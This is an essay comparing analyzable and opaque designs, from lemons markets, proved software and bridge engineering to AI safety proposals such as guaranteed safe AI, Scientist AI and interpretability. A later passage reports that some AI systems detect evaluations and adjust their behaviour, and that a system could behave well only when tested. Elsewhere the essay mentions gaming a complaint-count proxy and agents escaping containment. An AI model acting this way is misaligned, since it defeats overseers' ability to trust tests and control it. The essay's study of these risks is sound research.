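Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what happens when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. His example was used cars. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), gives a simple version with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

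Akerlof showed that trade can stop completely. Suppose car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than its price. Nobody buys at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

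Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought bad security products drive out good ones for the same reason bad used cars do, which is that buyers can't tell them apart and so won't pay more for the good ones. Software that has been proved correct has this problem, because the proof costs money and customers can't detect it by using the program. Unlike a car buyer, a customer can run a proof checker, but few do, and they would still have to read the specification to know what had been proved.

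Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that security companies are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security measures as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. The objection may well be true, but it doesn't help analyzable designs much. In Akerlof's model, trade continues when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about each car, but sellers still can't charge more for quality that nobody can see.

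Akerlof describes several remedies. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk, a brand name gives disappointed customers a company to avoid in future, and a licence shows that someone has checked the seller's competence. Intel's offer to replace faulty Pentiums worked like a guarantee, but Intel might not have made it if the error had been harder for customers to demonstrate.

### The advantage of an early lead

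Buyers may also choose a design because other people already use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived and people can drive on either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers switch to it, even if the other side would have been better.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. There are two types of buyer, each preferring a different technology, and both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. As an invented example, suppose half the buyers value an analyzable design at 10 units and an opaque one at 8, while the other half value them at 8 and 9. Each earlier buyer of a design adds 0.1 to its value. At first, everyone follows their own preference. But if the opaque design ever leads by more than 20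 buyers, that lead outweighs the first group's 2-unit preference for the analyzable one, and everyone chooses the opaque design from then on. Likewise, everyone chooses the analyzable design once it leads by more than 10. Buyers as a group would do better with the analyzable design, but the opaque one still wins about one time in three.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) writes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse lock-in, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make it worse.

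Anderson argued that software markets often work this way, which makes it rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new operating system also has to attract developers, and strict security controls make their work harder. Gabriel gave a similar explanation for why Unix spread.

The analyzable designs that succeeded were usually easy to add to what people already had. CompCert accepts ordinary C programs, Fiat Cryptography produces C code, and Google could write new parts of Android in Rust without replacing the old ones. An established rival clearly hurt SCOMP, the secure system that could not run existing software. Digital's security kernel could run ordinary VMS, but Digital still cancelled it for lack of customers.

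Arthur's model explains much less about the shift to learned models. Hand-written translation rules and chess evaluation functions both had a long head start but lost it within a few years. Google and the Stockfish developers could replace one component without asking users to change anything, and the new component performed much better.

### Who pays when a system fails

Anderson's evidence on liability comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result matches the inequality's prediction for a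 change in s.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the networks the traffic came from, since those networks could make their users install protection.

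A regulator can instead refuse to admit a product without evidence, which raises M. The quality of this evidence depends partly on who pays the examiner. Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it intended to use itself. Under the Common Criteria, which replaced it, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and so has a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson thought the system had worked badly in all of the half a dozen or so disputes over such evaluations in which he had been involved. He added that a certificate can harm users. For example, a court may be less willing to order the release of a product's design documents to someone fighting a forged digital signature if the product is certified.

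### Comparing the cases

The table compares twelve cases. "Yes" means that the condition favoured the analyzable design. The entries are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Case | Short, stable specification | Small performance gap | Builder bears failure costs | Gatekeeper | Need to diagnose faults quickly | What happened to the analyzable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems with proved designs (class A1) | Yes | No | No | Weak | No | Dropped out |
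| CompCert in aircraft and generators | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Niche |
| CompCert for ordinary software | Yes | No | No | No | No | Rarely used |
| Proved arithmetic at Intel | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Won |
| Proved cryptographic code in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Won |
| Rust in Android | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Gaining ground |
| Proved train control on Paris line 14 | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes, at first | No | Niche |
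| Linguists' translation rules | No | No | No | No | No | Dropped out |
| Stockfish's hand-written evaluation | No | No | No | No | No | Dropped out |
| Google's hand-built ranking signals | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Combined with learned models |
| Credit scorecards | No | Often | Partly | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Tesla's hand-written planner | No | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Dropped out |

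Every proved design in the table had a fairly short specification, but a short specification did not ensure survival. Class A1 systems had one and still lost. CompCert's theorem is the same for a laptop program as for an aircraft, so it cannot explain a difference in adoption between the two. A small performance gap was not enough either. The main Java project turned down a proved version of TimSort that was just as fast, and its maintainers, unlike Intel, did not face a bill for replacing faulty products.

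A short specification, a small performance gap and a builder who bears the consequences of failures seem to be sufficient together, because Intel and Google adopted formal proof under these conditions without a gatekeeper requiring it. These are only two clear cases, though Rust is close to a third.

An analyzable design can survive a large performance gap if a gatekeeper insists on it, but only if suppliers have no cheaper way to satisfy that gatekeeper. Airbus ran slow, unoptimised code for years because its engineers could not verify anything faster. Class C2 offered suppliers a cheaper alternative to Class A1, and the B method lost ground in Paris once RATP had to accept alternatives.

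The need to diagnose faults quickly helps analyzable designs survive but does not guarantee it. Google kept signals its engineers could read partly for this reason, and the Pittsburgh researchers rejected neural networks for pneumonia patients because of it. Tesla had the same need, since regulators can order it to correct unsafe behaviour, but it still replaced its hand-written planner.

Some cases don't fit any of these conditions. Jim Morris's text search was proved correct and was faster, but it still lost to a program that was easier to read. ACAS X is hard to classify because engineers can analyze its table of advice but can't read it.

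Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so twelve cases can't show how much each condition matters. The outcomes of these cases were also already known, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit. And the performance gap may be a result of losing as well as a cause. GCC is fast partly because so many people have worked on it, and they worked on it because so many others used it.

Failed projects are probably missing too. Digital's kernel is well documented because its engineers published a paper about it and Lipner later wrote its history, but a company that gives up on a proof has little reason to tell anyone. A fairer test would list projects when they start and follow all of them to the end.

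### Bridges that became easier to analyse

Sometimes engineers find a way to analyse the better-performing design. The history of bridges is a partial example.

A beam that rests on two supports pushes down on each with an unknown force. The two forces must add up to the total load, and the turning effects must balance. These two equations are enough to calculate both forces without knowing how stiff the beam is, so engineers call the structure statically determinate. If the beam continues over a third support, there are three unknown forces but still only two equations. The structure is then statically indeterminate, and the forces also depend on how the beam bends and whether any support has sunk.

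Continuous beams perform better than separate ones in some ways. Under an even load, a beam over two equal spans sags less than half as much as two separate beams with the same cross-section. But if the middle pier sank so far that it no longer carried any load, the continuous beam's largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, would quadruple, whereas two separate beams would only tilt as the pier sank.

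As a compromise, nineteenth-century engineers added hinges to continuous beams. One hinge for each extra unknown force makes the beam determinate again, according to teaching slides from the University of Michigan. Each hinge supplies a missing equation because it cannot resist bending, so the bending moment there is zero. The German engineer Heinrich Gerber patented this design in 1866, according to *Hinged Beams*.

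In the United States, bridges that were easier to analyse won out at first. Builders largely stopped using indeterminate trusses once analysing determinate ones had become an ordinary skill, according to *American Truss Bridge Connections in the 19th Century. II* (Gasparini and Simmons, 1997).

The French engineer Benoît Clapeyron had already published equations for continuous beams in 1857, but *Lachine Rapids Bridge* (Griggs, 2017) explains that engineers doubted the numbers they would have to put into them. They doubted that a bridge's stiffness was the same along its whole length, and they worried about sinking piers and temperature changes. When C. Shaler Smith designed a railway bridge near Montreal in the 1880s, he considered two versions with hinges before choosing a continuous one, partly because the riverbed was solid rock. In 1913, when the bridge had to carry heavier loads, the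 railway replaced it with simple spans.

Gustav Lindenthal's Sciotoville Bridge over the Ohio River, finished in 1917, also stood on rock. *Sciotoville Bridge* (Griggs, 2017) reports that Lindenthal expected its two continuous spans of 775 feet to use nearly 25 percent less material. He claimed it was stiffer than a cantilever bridge but only as stiff as simple spans. The engineer C. A. P. Turner replied that two simple spans would have been cheaper. American engineers had some reason to be cautious. According to a journal editorial about the bridge, investigators had found "astonishing errors in the distribution of the metal" in New York's Queensboro Bridge, which was also indeterminate.

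In 1930 Hardy Cross, a professor at the University of Illinois, published a ten-page paper that made the calculations much easier. Older methods required engineers to solve many equations at once. Cross's method, called moment distribution, reaches the answer by repeated corrections. Suppose a beam is fixed to a wall at each end and supported in the middle, with a load on the left half only. The engineer first imagines the beam clamped at the middle support. The load then produces a bending moment of, say, 120 units at each end of the left half and none in the right half. The engineer then imagines releasing the clamp, which lets the beam turn until the two sides balance. The halves are equally stiff, so each takes half of the 120 units, leaving 60 on both sides of the support. Half of each 60-unit correction carries over to the wall on that side, raising the moment from 120 to 150 at the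 left wall and from 0 to 30 at the right wall.

In a larger structure, each correction upsets the balance at neighbouring joints, so the engineer keeps going round the joints until the corrections are too small to matter. Eaton writes in *Hardy Cross and the "Moment Distribution Method"* that American engineering schools generally taught moment distribution by 1935 and that engineers relied on it until computers replaced it in the 1960s.

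Cross was therefore only one contributor to the return of continuous bridges. Smith and Lindenthal had built theirs before his paper, and Eaton mainly credits him with making concrete building frames practical. His method also didn't solve the problem of sinking piers. But it did reduce the effort needed to show that a design was safe, as did the work of other academics. TxDOT's *Historic Context*, a survey by the Texas transport department, says that new graphical methods in the 1920s and 1930s gave engineers across the country more confidence in continuous designs. A 1939 textbook, summarised in the Maryland State Highway Administration's *Rigid Frame Bridges*, still listed indeterminacy as a disadvantage of bridges whose deck and supports form one continuous frame. But it said that a competent engineer could overcome this, and that such bridges needed less steel and concrete and vibrated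 less.

Hinged bridges remained popular for decades because they were cheap and easy to build. According to TxDOT, American highway builders used girders with pinned joints most often between the late 1930s and the 1960s. They abandoned the design after a pin on Connecticut's Mianus River Bridge failed from fatigue and the bridge collapsed, killing people. The pins made the forces easy to calculate, but they also allowed one broken part to bring down a span. In a continuous frame, other parts can often take over some of the load.

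## What would AI that is aligned by construction require?

Alignment by construction requires a specification for the AI system and a way to show in advance that the system will meet it. Bridge engineers knew they had to show that the bridge would carry its load. Nobody has written a comparable requirement for a general-purpose AI system, which may advise a patient one minute and write software the next.

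The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on this. Its researchers thought that nobody could safely build a very capable AI system without first understanding in theory how it would reason. Standard theories of rational choice were little help, because they describe an agent that is outside its environment and has unlimited computing power. A real AI system runs on a computer inside its environment and might change its own program. MIRI tried to develop a theory of such agents. One result, from 2016, was an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In 2017 MIRI also began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than neural networks.

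At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that this newer work had largely failed. In early 2024, it said that alignment research in general was moving too slowly to prevent a catastrophe and turned to campaigning for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. By then, the most capable AI systems were all opaque neural networks.

### Checking the plan instead of the planner

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to get guarantees without understanding the AI itself. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can stay opaque because its output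 takes effect only if the verifier approves it. CompCert treats its unproved instruction scheduler the same way.

The paper grades possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a Level 3 world model is not comparable to a Level 3 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No measurable guarantee |
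| 1 | An opaque learned simulator | Human judges' impressions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against ones people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing that looks only at outputs |
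| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | Fuzzing that also looks at internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every situation | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
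| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

AI companies mostly rely on testing at the lower verifier levels, but Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require Level 8 or above. A designer can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

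### An opaque controller for a water tank

Suppose an opaque AI system decides when to pump water into a town's storage tank. Electricity prices change during the day, and the AI tries to keep the bill low. If the tank holds h cubic metres at the start of an hour, the pump adds u and the town uses d, then the amount at the end is

h′ = h + u − d, where 40 ≤ d ≤ 100.

This is the world model. The engineers can't predict exactly how much water people will use, so they allow for any rate between 40 and 100 cubic metres an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour in general, since an accurate model of people would probably be too complicated to read. The specification is that for the next six hours the tank must hold at least 200 cubic metres, as a reserve for firefighters, and at most 900.

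The tank now holds 500 cubic metres. The AI proposes leaving the pump off for four hours, until electricity gets cheaper. The verifier calculates that in the worst case the tank would fall to 500 − 4 × 100 = 100 cubic metres, and rejects the plan because that is below the reserve. The AI then proposes starting the pump an hour earlier.

| Hour | Water pumped in | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level |
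|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 460 |
| 2 | 0 | 300 | 420 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | 380 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 440 |
| 5 | 150 | 250 | 550 |
| 6 | 150 | 300 | 660 |

The level never leaves the permitted range, so the verifier approves the plan. The verifier needs no information about how the AI arrived at the plan. On the paper's scales, this example has roughly a Level 3 world model, a Level 3 specification and a Level 10 verifier.

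The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong, for example because a burst pipe drains the tank faster than the engineers allowed for. Suppose the chance of this is at most one in a thousand each hour. The six-hour plan then has at least a 0.999<sup>6</sup>, or about 99.4 percent, chance of meeting the specification. For a year-long plan, the guaranteed probability is less than 0.02 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving plans for limited periods and watching for signs that the model is wrong. If a meter shows the town using more than 100 cubic metres an hour, a simple backup controller can take over and turn on the pump.

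### Harm is harder to specify than a water level

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a detailed model of much of the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints by making them harder to file.

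The paper's main reply is to start with narrow properties, such as a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make certain pathogens. AI could also suggest specifications for people to consider and find cases where two of them conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because they also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for. That is only partly convincing, since companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers without defining harm. The ratings provide much weaker assurance, but they are enough to get a product to customers.

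Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argued, nobody could measure the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. With the DNA machine, for example, checking an order against a list of known pathogens is easy, but deciding whether a new sequence is dangerous requires a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

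They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the tank model does. The guarantee then accounts for what is unknown, but too much uncertainty makes it useless. If the town might use up to 500 cubic metres an hour and the pump could supply only 150, the verifier would have to reject every plan. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the model might exist only inside an opaque network, where nobody could audit it.

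Checking a plan can also be harder than making one. Lean can check a proof however it was found, but a verifier for a new drug might need as much biological knowledge as the AI that designed the drug. One reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that chip designers prove only the smaller parts of a processor correct and test the whole with random inputs. Even a proof about a single division circuit had taken seven and a half hours of computing. Other readers replied that this work has to be done only once, that engineers can combine proofs about parts, and that AI could formalise the reasons designers already have for thinking the chip works. These are good answers for chips, because their designers know what each part should do, but nobody designed the human body, so there is no such explanation to formalise.

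Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification enough before it was too late. This now looks too pessimistic for software, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. But making proofs easier doesn't supply the missing models of biology or human behaviour.

### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The original plan was to build tools for world models and proofs, train AI to use them, and test the results on physical systems such as power grids. ARIA hoped that successful trials would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would verify its outputs before they took effect.

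In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to train specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, so AI companies would probably soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

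ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its physical trials and turned to cybersecurity. It had based the trials partly on the hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it concluded was wrong. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

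According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was funding eight projects with £22 million by December 2026 to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects' targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA has therefore moved towards problems whose specifications engineers can write down, the kind where proof has worked before. If the projects succeed, an AI agent that tries to break out of its computer will find fewer flaws to exploit. This would be useful whether or not the agent is aligned, but it would not align it.

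### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks and another contributor to the 2024 paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is developing Scientist AI. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that AI systems pick up unwanted goals from the way companies train them. The systems first learn to imitate text written by people, who have their own goals, and are then rewarded for answers that people like.

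LawZero's design changes both steps. It records most text as a claim that somebody made, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. Suppose someone posts online that a certain mushroom is safe to eat. An ordinary language model learns to write similar posts. The Predictor has to estimate whether the mushroom really is safe. If it starts at 50 percent, and people write such posts about 80 percent of safe mushrooms and 40 percent of poisonous ones, the post should raise its estimate to

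(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67 percent.

The other change is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because customers read the prediction and withdrew their money. A system rewarded for being right could learn to make predictions that cause the events they predict. LawZero would train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. It could add the bank's failure to the data for a later version, but not use it to reward the version that made the prediction.

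When the whole system has to act, separate code that people can audit proposes the action. The Predictor estimates the risk of harm, and the code blocks the action if the risk is too high. Scientist AI could check the actions of other companies' AI agents in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly generated Predictors by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training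 rewards harm.

A tiny R is not very reassuring on its own, because networks that play chess well are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them easily. The argument therefore depends mostly on C, and the reasons for thinking C is small are plausible but theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which would make them hard to audit.

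Much of the system doesn't exist yet. The paper lists requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as under construction. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for the work, a large sum for a non-profit but far less than the leading AI companies spend.

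### The alignment tax

Even a design that works will have little effect if nobody uses it. In *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger divided this problem into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to build a system without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system does its job as well as the alternatives. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation already existed, so development was not an obstacle, but it performed worse than the alternative.

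Scientist AI could have trouble with both. LawZero has to convert an enormous amount of text into a new format, and its rules forbid rewarding the Predictor for results in the world, which is a common way to train capable agents. LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but many customers want an AI that gets things done, and accurate predictions are only part of that. Scientist AI has an easier task as a guardrail, because another company's model carries out the customer's tasks. The drawbacks are then the extra computing, the delay and the harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

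Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk for everything developers give up by choosing an aligned system over an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, they have no reason to choose the unaligned system. If nobody knows how to align a system, the tax is effectively infinite. Researchers can try to lower the tax, and governments can try to make developers accept it. In the water tank example, the tax includes the cost of building the verifier and the higher electricity bill for the second plan, even though the first plan would probably have been fine on most days.

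Dalrymple and colleagues expect the tax on guaranteed safe AI to fall over time, because a company could reuse its specification and verification methods, whereas it has to repeat its tests for every new model. They also think proofs could help rivals agree to accept the tax together, because each could check the other's proof instead of relying on trust. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries accepted partly because they could verify each other's compliance. Ammann points out that an outsider would still need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system actually in use.

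### Working with the methods that are winning

Christiano argued in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) that researchers should try to align the kind of AI that companies were already building. Developers might reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, without any new insight into intelligence. If so, an alignment method that only works for some other design would be useless when human-level AI arrived. Researchers can also experiment on existing systems and find out quickly which ideas fail.

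Events since then have mostly supported this argument. MIRI did not find a more understandable replacement for neural networks, and ARIA gave up training specialised AI because general models were improving so fast. A safety method that works on the leading models also doesn't require anyone to switch products, an advantage that helped CompCert and Rust where they succeeded.

The evidence that this approach works comes largely from tests, which is a weakness because some models can tell when they are being tested. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite mounting evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, including new abilities to detect an evaluation and adjust to it.

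The usual calculation from a clean test record assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. A model that suspects it is being tested may not, though suspicion does not always change its behaviour. A thousand runs without a failure would normally limit the failure rate to about 0.3 percent. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 would clearly resemble ordinary use, and those alone would limit the rate to about 7.5 percent. Even that may be too optimistic, since a model might suspect a test without revealing it. More runs of the same test would not solve the problem if the model recognises those too. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about a system that deliberately behaves well whenever it detects a test.

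They also mention that a guarantee could instead come from extracting readable rules from a trained network and proving that those rules are safe. This could be easier where nobody can build a good enough world model. But they suspect it will often be harder, because what a network has learned can be much more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays well.

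## Can neural networks be made readable without losing performance?

Extracting rules from a trained network would be easier if training had produced a tidier network. Some researchers are therefore trying to build language models whose inner parts people can read. Others rely on the steps that many models write out while solving a problem, which a person can read without understanding the network. Both groups compete with developers who care mainly about performance.

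### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a series of tokens and predict the next one. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a group of neurons then processes the result.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied a possible reason why many neurons respond to unrelated things. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but only a few concepts matter at any moment. It can represent each concept as a pattern across several neurons and let the patterns overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts.

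| Concept in the text | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for cars, the next layer multiplies each neuron's output by the number in the "cars" row and adds the results. For a text about cars, the total is 1. The tests for cats and rain both give −0.5, which the network replaces with zero. If a text mentions both cats and cars, the neurons output 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for cats and cars each give only 0.5. This is tolerable if the two seldom appear together. But neither neuron represents a single concept. Giving each concept its own neuron would fix that, but the network could then represent only two concepts.

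Earlier that year, Anthropic had tried to discourage this sharing with a new formula for the neurons, the softmax linear unit:

output<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>x<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the total that reaches neuron i. Totals of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the signal for a concept with its own neuron is almost unchanged. Totals of 2, 2 and 2 each shrink to 0.67, which penalises a concept spread over several neurons. In blind tests, the share of neurons that people could explain rose from about 35 to 60 percent.

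The new formula made the models worse at predicting text until the researchers added a step that rescales the outputs. That step restored performance, but it can magnify very small outputs. The researchers found signs that the network was storing other concepts in them, and suspected that they had made some concepts easier to read by hiding others more deeply.

### Networks with most connections removed

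In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, removing those connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, which left each neuron with few enough connections for a researcher to follow.

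To find out how a model did a particular job, the team looked for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average output. They call such a set a circuit. One job was to close quoted text, which in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. Two neurons in the first layer react to the opening mark. One switches on for either kind, while the other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention step in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's number from there. The model predicts a double mark if the number is positive and a single one if it is negative.

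To test whether the units in their circuits mattered, the team removed only those units, and the models became much worse at the tasks. They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model computes how many lists are open by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. The team reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. For this one behaviour, the sparse model was analyzable in the full sense, because the researchers derived a failure from its structure before they saw it.

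The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. At a given model size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this tradeoff.

However, a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full grids of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Most programmers avoided CompCert even though its performance gap was far smaller. Gao and colleagues also could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they called their work "a very ambitious bet".

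The disadvantages of a sparse model would matter less if it were used only to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. A combination of sparse and dense layers could still predict text well. In principle, a researcher could find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it, and watch the effect on the dense one.

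A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The other weights are zero and need no explanation. But the paper's dense comparison model, Pythia-70m, has only about 70 million weights, while some current language models have trillions.

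### Predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, an American start-up, has built a much larger readable model by making only one part of it readable. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has about eight billion weights. Before the model predicts a token, it has to express its internal state mostly as a list of concepts. People named about 33,000 of these concepts in advance, and the model learned about 100,000 more by itself. Each concept has a strength, and the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the strengths.

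Suppose the concept "rain" has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 2 for the word "umbrella", and "beach" has a strength of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Together they add 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 to the score of "umbrella". Someone who thinks the beach is irrelevant can switch that concept off, which lowers that sum to 1.6. The readable models of pneumonia risk use the same arithmetic.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much text, so the performance gap may be small. But an ordinary transformer computes how strongly each concept applies, and nobody can read how it identifies a text as being about rain. Somebody also has to work out what the 100,000 learned concepts mean. Information the concepts can't express passes through a separate, unlabeled channel, because the model would predict less well without it.

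### Are ordinary networks readable already?

All these designs assume that ordinary networks are tangled. Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks this assumption was a mistake. The main evidence in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image classifier examined in *Zoom In*. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When the network was retrained with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so if Cammarata is right, the same changes improved both performance and readability.

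The essay also gives a different explanation for neurons with several meanings. In one example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things, but each new meaning had developed sensibly from the one before.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures depend on how one counts weak responses and defines a single job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model, by its most generous measure. Better tools can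 explain some of that difference, but a looser standard for calling a neuron interpretable might too.

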